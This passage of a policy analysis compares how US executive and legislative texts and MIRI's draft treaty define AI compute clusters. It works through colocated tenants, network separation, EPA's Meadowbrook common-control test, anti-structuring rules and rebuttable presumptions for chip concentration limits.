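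The bill defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies running a cluster jointly couldn't each deny being its operator.

The moratorium bill covers equipment "owned or operated by the same entity", whether the site has one occupant or many. Suppose a landlord owns a 24-megawatt building with liquid cooling and leases a quarter of it to each of four tenants. The U.S. Senate text covers both buildings and server racks. The landlord's building, at 24 megawatts, is above the bill's 20-megawatt threshold, but each tenant's racks, at 6 megawatts, are well below it. The clause about occupants favors counting by building, because it would have little effect if each tenant's racks were counted separately. The bill would also require public reports listing "all financial vehicles involved" in running each data center, which would help regulators find chip owners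 that have no staff on site.

| Text | Wording | Colocation | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and Commerce proposal | "Acquire, develop, or possess" | Each tenant, for its own chips | Provider, and the customer if its contract amounts to possession |
| SB 1047 | "Operates" | Tenant, though it has no customer to identify | Provider |
| Moratorium bill | "Owned or operated by the same entity" | Landlord for the building, possibly tenants for their racks | Provider, and the landlord if it is a different company |

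### Twenty-four chips and four tenants

Suppose the limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and a landlord called Elm owns a small building where a hospital, a bank, a film studio and a university laboratory each keep six H100s. The four tenants are unrelated, and their chips are in separate cages on separate networks.

Under a location test, the building's 24 chips count together and exceed the limit. A network test would count them as four groups of six, and an ownership test as six chips for each of four owners, so neither test would put anyone over the limit. MIRI's draft treaty would cover the building, because being "physically co-located" is enough for chips to count as one cluster.

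The location test gives a clear count but an odd result. The first two tenants complied with the law until a third moved in and brought the total to 18. None of the tenants did anything wrong, and possibly none knows how many chips the others have. If one of the four leaves, 18 chips remain, so two tenants would have to leave. Only Elm, the landlord, could have foreseen the problem and refused the third lease, so if a limit counts chips by building, the duty to comply falls most naturally on the landlord.

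Suppose instead that the four tenants rent out their chips, and a company called Hazel rents all 24. Nothing in the building or the ownership records changes. But on MIRI's assumptions about speed, six chips would take more than five years to reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, while 24 would take about 16 months if they worked together without losses. The table shows how each test classifies the building.

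| Test | Four unrelated tenants | Hazel rents all 24 for separate jobs | Hazel trains one model on all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Location, under common control | 6 each | 24 only if control covers what the chips run | 24 only if control covers what the chips run |
| Network | 6 each | 6 each | 24 if fast cables join the cages, otherwise 6 each |
| Common ownership | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
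| Combined capacity | Needs another test | Needs another test | Needs another test |
| Joint use | 6 each | 6 each | 24 |
| Right to use the chips | 6 each | 24 | 24 |

The count in the last row, which isn't one of the four main tests, always rises when Hazel signs. The only other row that can change then is location under common control, and only if control includes what the chips run. The export rule of November 2026 already counts roughly by the right to use chips, since it is based on how much computing power a restricted customer can reach remotely. The plain location test is over the limit in every column, so it can't distinguish a harmless building from one where a single customer has gathered all the chips.

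### How separate two networks in one building are

The network row depends on the cages staying separate. One way to keep them separate is to give each tenant its own switches and run no cable between the cages. Joining them then takes physical work, but colocation operators routinely sell such cables, and a technician can install one within hours. The installation leaves behind a cable, a work order and an invoice.

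Elm might instead connect all four tenants to its own switches and keep them apart with settings that make one switch behave like several. An administrator can merge those networks remotely in minutes and separate them again before anyone visits. Cloud providers connect all their servers to one large network so that they can rent any group of servers to one customer, and they rely on software to keep customers out of each other's traffic.

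Shared switches also make the American formula ambiguous. If each cage has a 400 Gbit/s link to Elm's switch, a chain of connections faster than 100 Gbit/s links the servers. A regulator could call the servers "transitively connected" even if the settings block every message between tenants. The tenants would answer that machines that can't exchange data aren't connected.

An inspector can rely on physical evidence: where the cables go, which ports are empty, and whether the seals from her last visit are intact. She can check this against Elm's invoices for new cables, which Elm has a financial reason to issue. A saved copy of the switch settings shows only how the switches were set on the day it was saved, and the operator's own logs are weaker still because the operator can edit them.

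As with link speed, it is safer to define a cluster by its installed equipment than by its settings. This would be strict on cloud companies, because a hall of 120,000 H100s divided among 200 customers would count as one cluster even though each customer uses only a small part of it. That seems right for a reporting rule, since the provider could assign the whole hall to one customer overnight. Under a cap, however, providers would have to divide their halls physically and could no longer move capacity to wherever customers need it.

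Even if the cages in a building have no physical connection to each other, each still has an internet connection. Covenant-72B's participants trained together over ordinary internet links, so Hazel could do the same across four cages that share only the building.

### The Meadowbrook letter

A location test that covers only facilities under common control, like the moratorium bill's, depends on what "control" means when companies share a site but have different owners. EPA (2018) addressed this question in a letter about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned a plant next to a Pennsylvania landfill run by a separate company, Keystone. Meadowbrook expected to buy all of the landfill's gas, receive it by pipeline and turn it into natural gas for sale. The two sites touched and belonged to the same industry group, so whether they were one source of pollution depended on whether they were under common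 control.

EPA had previously weighed many factors, such as shared staff, shared equipment and how much one company depended on the other. In some cases it had found control merely because two companies could influence each other's output. It conceded that its past decisions could support either answer for Meadowbrook, and replaced its earlier approach with a narrower test that defined control as "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other". Those decisions had to affect whether air pollution rules applied or whether a company complied with them.

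EPA's main reason was that treating the two companies as one source would be unfair. A Keystone manager would have to certify that Meadowbrook was obeying its permit, without access to Meadowbrook's equipment, and could be liable if it wasn't.

The test is narrow. Meadowbrook could refuse the gas at any time, which would force Keystone to burn it. EPA accepted that this was arguably control. But Keystone had enough flares to burn all its gas and ran them itself, so it could comply with the rules without Meadowbrook's help. EPA advised that the two were separate and left the decision to Pennsylvania.

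For a chip limit, the equivalent test is whether one party can dictate how many chips another installs or what those chips compute. Elm can stop a tenant's chips by cutting off the electricity, but that gives it no say in what they run, so it doesn't control its tenants in this sense. A lease that let Elm order servers removed would give it control. Hazel probably has control under its contract, because EPA counts contracts that let one company direct specific activities of another. A chip law with this test would not combine the four tenants' chips, but it would count 24 chips for Hazel.

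There are reasons to be careful about borrowing EPA's new test for chip limits. EPA relied on Meadowbrook's own description of the deal and noted that the facts might turn out differently. For a chip limit, a developer's account of its suppliers' independence would be weak evidence. EPA also said that its permit programs weren't meant to cover as many sources as possible, while regulators enforcing a concentration limit have to find every group of chips that could train a banned model. In a footnote, EPA added that nobody should use the new test to "artificially separate a source" and so escape the rules, but it didn't explain how to recognize an artificial separation.

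The letter isn't binding, but EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026, still lists it as guidance. Under the letter, economic dependence doesn't establish control by itself, but opponents of new projects emphasize it. The law firm WilmerHale warns that plaintiffs may challenge a decision to treat a data center and its power plant as separate sources, especially if the two are "colocated, codeveloped or economically interdependent".

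The *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) from Virginia's environmental regulator, DEQ, generally treat data centers less than an eighth of a mile apart as adjacent and those at least a quarter of a mile apart as separate. A footnote adds that this presumes common ownership, so neighboring data centers owned by unrelated companies would usually still count as two sources of air pollution.

At the East Wenatchee site, tenants once held the permits for the diesel generators that served the Costco and VMware parts of one building. Sabey, the landlord, later took over the generators, and Vicente's *Technical Support Document* (2026), written for the state's review of a new building there, adds them to Sabey's total "due to the common control". They account for 15.7 of the total's 77.9 permitted tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which is below the 100-ton threshold. The total leaves out the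 generators that T-Mobile and BlackRock use under their own approvals. A chip count by operator would likewise change if a landlord took over its tenants' servers or handed its own servers to them.

### Counting twice and counting for nobody

When several companies are involved with the same chips, a loosely worded law can lead a regulator to count those chips more than once. Suppose a special-purpose company owns 1,000 H100s and leases them to a cloud provider, which keeps them in a landlord's hall and rents them all to one developer. If the law requires reports from anyone who owns, houses, operates or uses chips, a regulator who adds up the reports gets 4,000. This would badly inflate a national total, but the regulator can easily match the reports if each one lists the site and the chips' serial numbers.

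It is worse if nobody reports the chips, because then there is no report to correct. If three unrelated providers each have 40,000 H100s and one developer rents all 120,000, the chips can together perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the executive order's threshold. But no provider has a cluster that large, and the developer possesses no chips, so a reporting duty on operators alone or owners alone misses this case.

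A duty on users alone would cover the developer, but it would work only if the developer told the truth. It would be better to put duties on both the operator and the user, because each knows things the other doesn't. A provider knows how many chips it has installed, who pays for them and how to shut them off, but not what its customer rents elsewhere. The customer knows its total and what it is training, but has a reason to hide both. If the developer had to declare its total and each provider had to declare its largest customers, three providers each reporting 40,000 chips under the same name would expose a false declaration. In Elm's building, the four tenants would each report six chips rented to Hazel.

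EPA's fairness point suggests that the law shouldn't hold a colocation landlord responsible for what a tenant trains, because the landlord can't see inside a locked server. The landlord can report who leases space, how much power each tenant draws and which cables it has installed between cages. But power readings would reveal little under a limit as low as 16 chips.

Resellers are harder to handle because a customer may rent from a company that itself rents from a cloud provider, and the provider's records would then show only the reseller. Each company in the chain would have to identify the next, down to whoever chooses what code the chips run. The duty should stop there, so that a person who only types questions into a chatbot has nothing to file. Providers will object that the records expose their customers' business. SB 1047 partly addressed that concern by letting operators set reasonable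 conditions to avoid collecting unnecessary personal information.

MIRI proposes that owners of small clusters above its limit send their chips to monitored data centers, keep title to them and use them remotely. A hospital with six H100s, for example, would still own them but would log in to them as a cloud customer does. Inspectors would have fewer buildings to watch and could control the network settings themselves. But the hospital would have to send patients' scans off site and trust whoever has physical custody of its hardware. The monitored centers would also hold chips from many small owners, so if monitoring failed there, someone could connect far more than 24 chips.

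## Combining the tests and applying them to the same facts

Each of the four tests misclassifies some arrangement that another test classifies correctly. Counting by building counts the chips of Elm's four unrelated tenants together, while counting by owner misses three companies that pool their chips. All five published definitions therefore combine at least two tests, and how much each definition covers depends heavily on whether it joins them with "and" or "or".

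### What "and" and "or" do

If a drafter joins two tests with "and", a group of chips counts as a cluster only if it passes both, so adding tests can only reduce the number of groups the law covers. If the drafter uses "or", passing one test is enough, so adding tests can only increase that number.

The choice between "and" and "or" also changes the cost of avoidance. Suppose a company could fail a location test by moving half its chips to another site for $200 million, and a network test by slowing its links for $50 million. It would pay $50 million to avoid an "and" definition, because failing one test is enough, and up to $250 million to avoid an "or" definition, because it must fail both. An "and" definition is therefore only as strong as the test that is easiest to fail. But an "or" definition also catches people who aren't avoiding anything, such as tenants who happen to share a building.

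In either case, drafters have to join the size threshold to the rest of the definition with "and", because a law that covered chips "in one building or above 10^20 operations per second" would count two chips in an office as a cluster.

The executive order, SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal join their tests with "and", so a cluster must meet all of them. MIRI's draft treaty joins its tests for grouping chips with "or", so meeting one is enough. The moratorium bill mostly uses "and", but its location test is a list of alternatives ending with "otherwise connected", which makes that test much broader than the executive order's requirement of a single data center.

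When a definition joins its tests with "or", a group might grow by passing different tests at different points. Suppose a tenant in a shared building has a fast cable to its own site in another city. The tenant's chips share a location with its neighbors' chips and a network with its own distant chips. If a group can combine both links, the neighbors' chips belong to the same cluster as the distant chips, even if the neighbors have no connection to that site. The treaty doesn't settle whether links can be combined this way. A drafter could prevent this by requiring every chip in a group to pass the same test.

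### Three sets of 120,000 chips

The differences are easiest to see on identical hardware. Each of the following arrangements has 120,000 H100s, with a combined capacity of about 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision:

- One company has two campuses 800 km apart, with 60,000 chips on each, and a 400 Gbit/s fiber link joins them.
- Ten unrelated tenants each keep 12,000 of their own chips in one landlord's building, on separate networks.
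- One parent company has four subsidiaries in four cities, with 30,000 chips each and no link between them.

The table applies each text's rule for grouping chips but replaces its threshold with 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. No campus, tenant or subsidiary reaches that alone, so whether the threshold is met depends entirely on which chips each text counts together.

| Text | Two linked campuses | Ten tenants, one building | Four unlinked subsidiaries |
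|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Unclear | No | No |
| Commerce proposal | Unclear | No | No |
| MIRI draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Unclear | Unclear | No |

Using a common threshold changes the results most for the treaty and the moratorium bill. Each tenant alone would have 750 times the treaty's own limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The moratorium bill's 20-megawatt threshold would cover each campus and each subsidiary separately if they had dense racks or liquid cooling. A single tenant's chips would draw about 12 to 18 megawatts, so the bill would cover them alone only through its "at scale" wording.

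Two campuses 800 km apart aren't a "single datacenter", and ten separate networks aren't transitively connected. The treaty covers the campuses because their link is faster than 25 Gbit/s, and the tenants because they are "physically co-located". The moratorium bill's ownership test would group the four subsidiaries, but its location test wouldn't. "Otherwise connected" can't mean sharing a parent company, because the bill's separate requirement of common control would then add nothing.

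A limit on large training runs should probably count the two campuses together. Over a 400 Gbit/s link, they could exchange a full set of updates for a 671-billion-parameter model in about 27 seconds. Doing so every 100 ten-second steps would add less than 3% to the training time. The ten tenants pose no comparable risk unless one customer rents from several of them. Only the treaty's definition certainly covers the campuses, and it also covers the tenants.

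### Where the wording gives no clear answer

Whether the two campuses count as one cluster under the California and Commerce definitions depends on the phrase "data center networking". The fiber exceeds both speed thresholds if an inspector treats it as one 400 Gbit/s link rather than four 100 Gbit/s links. The campuses are separate if the phrase means networking inside a data center, but they are one cluster if it means the kind of equipment that data centers use.

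There is a reasonable argument for the wider meaning. Both sets of drafters started from the executive order's formula and left out its requirement of a single data center, and courts often assume that such an omission is deliberate. The counterargument is that "data center" must restrict "networking" somehow. The request for comments in Commerce's Federal Register notice omits "data center", and the wider meaning would apply under that wording.

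Under the moratorium bill, the answer for the campuses depends on the undefined phrase "otherwise connected", which probably covers a dedicated line like this one.

The U.S. Senate text is unclear about the tenants' building for a different reason. The landlord owns the building, but the tenants own all the racks. If supplying power and cooling counts as operating the racks, the landlord has 120,000 chips, and otherwise it has none. The bill's clause on multi-occupant sites favors the first reading. The problem is larger when a regulator has to count chips than under the bill's own threshold, because a building's rated power capacity doesn't depend on who owns the machines inside.

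The treaty's answer is uncertain because its definition opens with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Read literally, the "or" means that a set of chips doesn't need to be networked, so the four subsidiaries' chips would count together. Article V supports that reading, since it paraphrases the definition as "a set of chips with capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". The bandwidth test could lead to the same result, because it adds up the bandwidth between separate servers without requiring a path between all of them, and the cables inside any one of the four sites already exceed 25 Gbit/s.

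Other parts of the draft by Scher and colleagues support the opposite reading. Their notes describe the clusters as "sets of interconnected chips above a small size". Article V also lets owners keep chips that aren't part of a covered cluster outside monitored facilities, as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into one. If any set of chips qualified, every AI chip in the world would belong to a covered cluster, because it could be counted together with enough others, and that permission would apply to nobody. This is the better argument, so the intended answer is almost certainly no.

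At the treaty's actual limit, the doubt would affect small holders, such as a company with 10 H100s in each of four cities. Negotiators could remove the doubt by deleting "any set of AI chips or" and requiring the bandwidth to run between the groups in question.

### A rule against splitting

Better wording can't remove every gap, because a company can always arrange its chips to fall just outside a precise definition. American financial law has the same problem with cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a person can try to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. Two rules deal with this.

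One is an aggregation rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day therefore trigger a report, but deposits of $9,000 at one bank on Monday and $9,000 at another on Tuesday don't.

The other is a ban on "structuring", which means splitting transactions to avoid the reports. The regulation, eCFR's *Structured transactions*, forbids causing a bank to miss a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. The manual of the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, quotes a definition that covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days". The two $9,000 deposits can break this rule only if the depositor meant to avoid a report.

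*Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads on different cloud providers, and Ansari compares it to the evasion of money-laundering rules. Investigators could look for it by checking how much data a group of chips sends and which internet addresses it contacts, but detection is difficult because each provider sees only its own part and a developer could lengthen the time between exchanges to disguise the pattern.

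A chip law could copy both rules. It could require each cloud provider to add up all the chips it knows one customer is renting, across all its data centers and accounts. It could also forbid dividing the ownership, location, network connections or use of AI chips to keep them from counting as one cluster. The second rule would apply to the company with two campuses if its planning documents showed that it chose 60,000 chips per site to stay below the limit. It wouldn't apply if the company split the chips because neither site had enough electricity for 120,000.

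The draft treaty already has a clause like this. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to move clusters into monitored facilities, and small stockpiles outside those facilities may not be rotated among sites to defeat monitoring. The wording should distinguish evasion from compliance more carefully. A company that gets below a limit by selling 20,000 chips to an unrelated buyer has complied, but a company that transfers them to a friendly firm and can reclaim them has not.

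The main weakness of such a clause is that purpose is hard to prove, since companies have ordinary reasons to use several sites and subsidiaries. Useful evidence would include a series of holdings just below the threshold, or a transfer shortly before a reporting date. In its comments on the Commerce proposal, MIRI (2024) asked for data that would help, including the types and numbers of chips in each cluster, the connections between them and the buyers of any hardware companies had sold. It also asked for information on customers below the reporting threshold, because small purchases might indicate attempts to get around the rule.

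Investigators would have far fewer cases to examine at a high threshold. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, so an agency could study each one's corporate structure. If the rule started at 16 chips, the agency would have to determine the motives of thousands of small owners.

The law would also have to specify what happens after a finding of evasion. A fine alone would leave the chips where they are. Under a cap, the divided chips should count as one cluster from the date of the split, so that the company also has to reduce its holdings or get a permit.

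### A presumption that the holder can rebut

Drafters can avoid some arguments about purpose by having the law presume that certain chips are one cluster unless the holder shows otherwise. The holder knows how its machines connect and what they run, while a regulator would have to find out, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the holder. The exemption in the futures rules for owners who trade independently works in much the same way.

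For example, a law could presume that chips count together if they share a building or a controlling company. A holder could then rebut the presumption by showing that the chips have no fast connection and no common user. Applied to the three arrangements, that rule would give these results:

- The company with two campuses would fail to rebut it because of its fiber link.
- The ten tenants could rebut it with proof of separate ownership and separate cables, and a list of customers showing that nobody rents from more than one of them.
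- The parent of the four subsidiaries could rebut it for as long as the sites stayed unlinked and ran separate jobs. It would have to notify the regulator before connecting them.

A rebuttable presumption keeps most of the reach of an "or" definition and lets harmless owners exempt themselves. It also creates paperwork for them. At a threshold of 16 chips, a hospital would have to prove that it isn't training a large model. Where possible, the evidence should be something an inspector can physically check, such as a cable plan. In American criminal trials the prosecution has to prove every element of an offense, so the presumption fits permits and civil penalties better than prison sentences.

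The treaty contains a presumption about aims, but none about grouping chips. In both the If Anyone Builds It version and the later one, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The article has no provision for rebutting this, so a developer who broke a limit by mistake would have to rely on the treaty's general process for settling disputes.

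### Figures that an agency can change

Three of the five texts would let officials change technical figures, but not the same ones. The executive order, in the Federal Register, told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "set of technical conditions" for clusters and update it regularly. SB 1047, according to AGORA's copy, would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold for AI models from 2027, with the old figure staying in force until the agency acted. But it fixed the cluster figures of 100 gigabits and 10^20 operations per second in the statute, so only the legislature could have changed them. If chips had improved, the cluster definition could have become outdated even if the agency kept the model definition current.

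The treaty has the fastest procedure. The head of its technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any council member could veto it. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a lasting change.

Commerce's experience suggests limiting what an agency may change. The order let the department change the tests themselves as well as the numbers, and the department used that power to propose dropping the single-data-center requirement. That moved the two linked campuses from "no" to "unclear", and the department did not explain why. A statute could fix the tests and the words that join them, and let the agency change only the speed, capacity and memory figures. An express power to set a figure is also easier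 to defend in court than an agency's interpretation of a vague phrase.

The law should also state the purpose of updates, because people disagree about whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Commerce expected more companies to reach its thresholds as AI spread, and noted that updates might limit how many the rule covered, which implies raising the thresholds. MIRI argued that regulators might have to lower them, because better algorithms were halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the threshold would have to be divided by eight after two years, from about 101,000 H100s to 12,600. Each of the ten tenants, with 12,000 chips, would then be just below the limit on its own.

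Agencies can clear up smaller questions, such as number formats and sparsity, through guidance. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) asked Commerce for "consistent guidance for measuring and reporting compute". Guidance would help less with a phrase like "data center networking", which determines who is covered and so should be defined in the rule.

### Objections to hardware-based definitions

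Some critics reject computing power as a measure altogether. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told Commerce that computing power is a "poor measure of AI model risk" because some models that use a lot of it may pose little threat, while more efficient ones could be much more dangerous. It proposed thresholds based on performance, which would change as AI improved. It also worried about open-source projects, where many people contribute and nobody clearly "owns" or "possesses" the model. The same problem would arise for a training run over the internet that anyone can join.

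Supporters of computing thresholds accept much of this. MIRI listed several ways a model can become more capable without much more training, including fine-tuning, access to outside tools and extra computing while it answers questions. MIRI still considered training compute the best measure available. In its own comments, Encode called such thresholds "likely the best proxy for risk currently available" but wanted regulators to modify or abandon them as soon as possible. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

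The strongest reply to the Center for Data Innovation's objection is that a regulator can test a model's performance only once the model exists, whereas a concentration limit is supposed to work before training starts. The objection is therefore more persuasive against the part of the Commerce proposal that covers models than against the part that covers clusters. It is also more persuasive against a ban than against a reporting requirement, because a wrongly classified weather center would lose its machine under a ban but would only have to file a report under a reporting requirement.

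The point about extra computing at the answering stage is stronger, because chips that serve separate copies of a model don't need fast links between those copies. If that kind of computing becomes a larger source of risk, a definition that requires both a minimum capacity and a fast network will miss much of the relevant hardware, however low the capacity threshold.

Another objection is that broad wording covers ordinary computers. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, complained that the AI Diffusion Framework put a worldwide licensing regime on "mainstream computing products", including consumer products, "regardless of use case or cluster size". This complaint about export rules for individual chips is partly an argument for cluster definitions, which exempt small holdings. But a cluster definition that includes the phrase "any set of AI chips" could also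 cover ordinary computers.

The treaty's drafters reply that few individuals own 16 H100s and that nobody would reach that threshold with a few old gaming consoles. They concede that the definition could cover military and intelligence data centers that have nothing to do with AI, and they would allow different inspection methods for them. The threshold protects hobbyists better than universities and hospitals, which can own more than 16 H100s for harmless reasons and would need an exemption or a rebuttable presumption.

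Critics on the other side object that narrow wording encourages companies to restructure, and the history of export controls supports them. Under the 2022 rules, Chinese companies could still get chips through data centers they ran abroad. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the October 2023 revision addressed this by restricting purchases by companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located. CSET expected the change to work against that route but said cloud providers headquartered elsewhere remained a problem.
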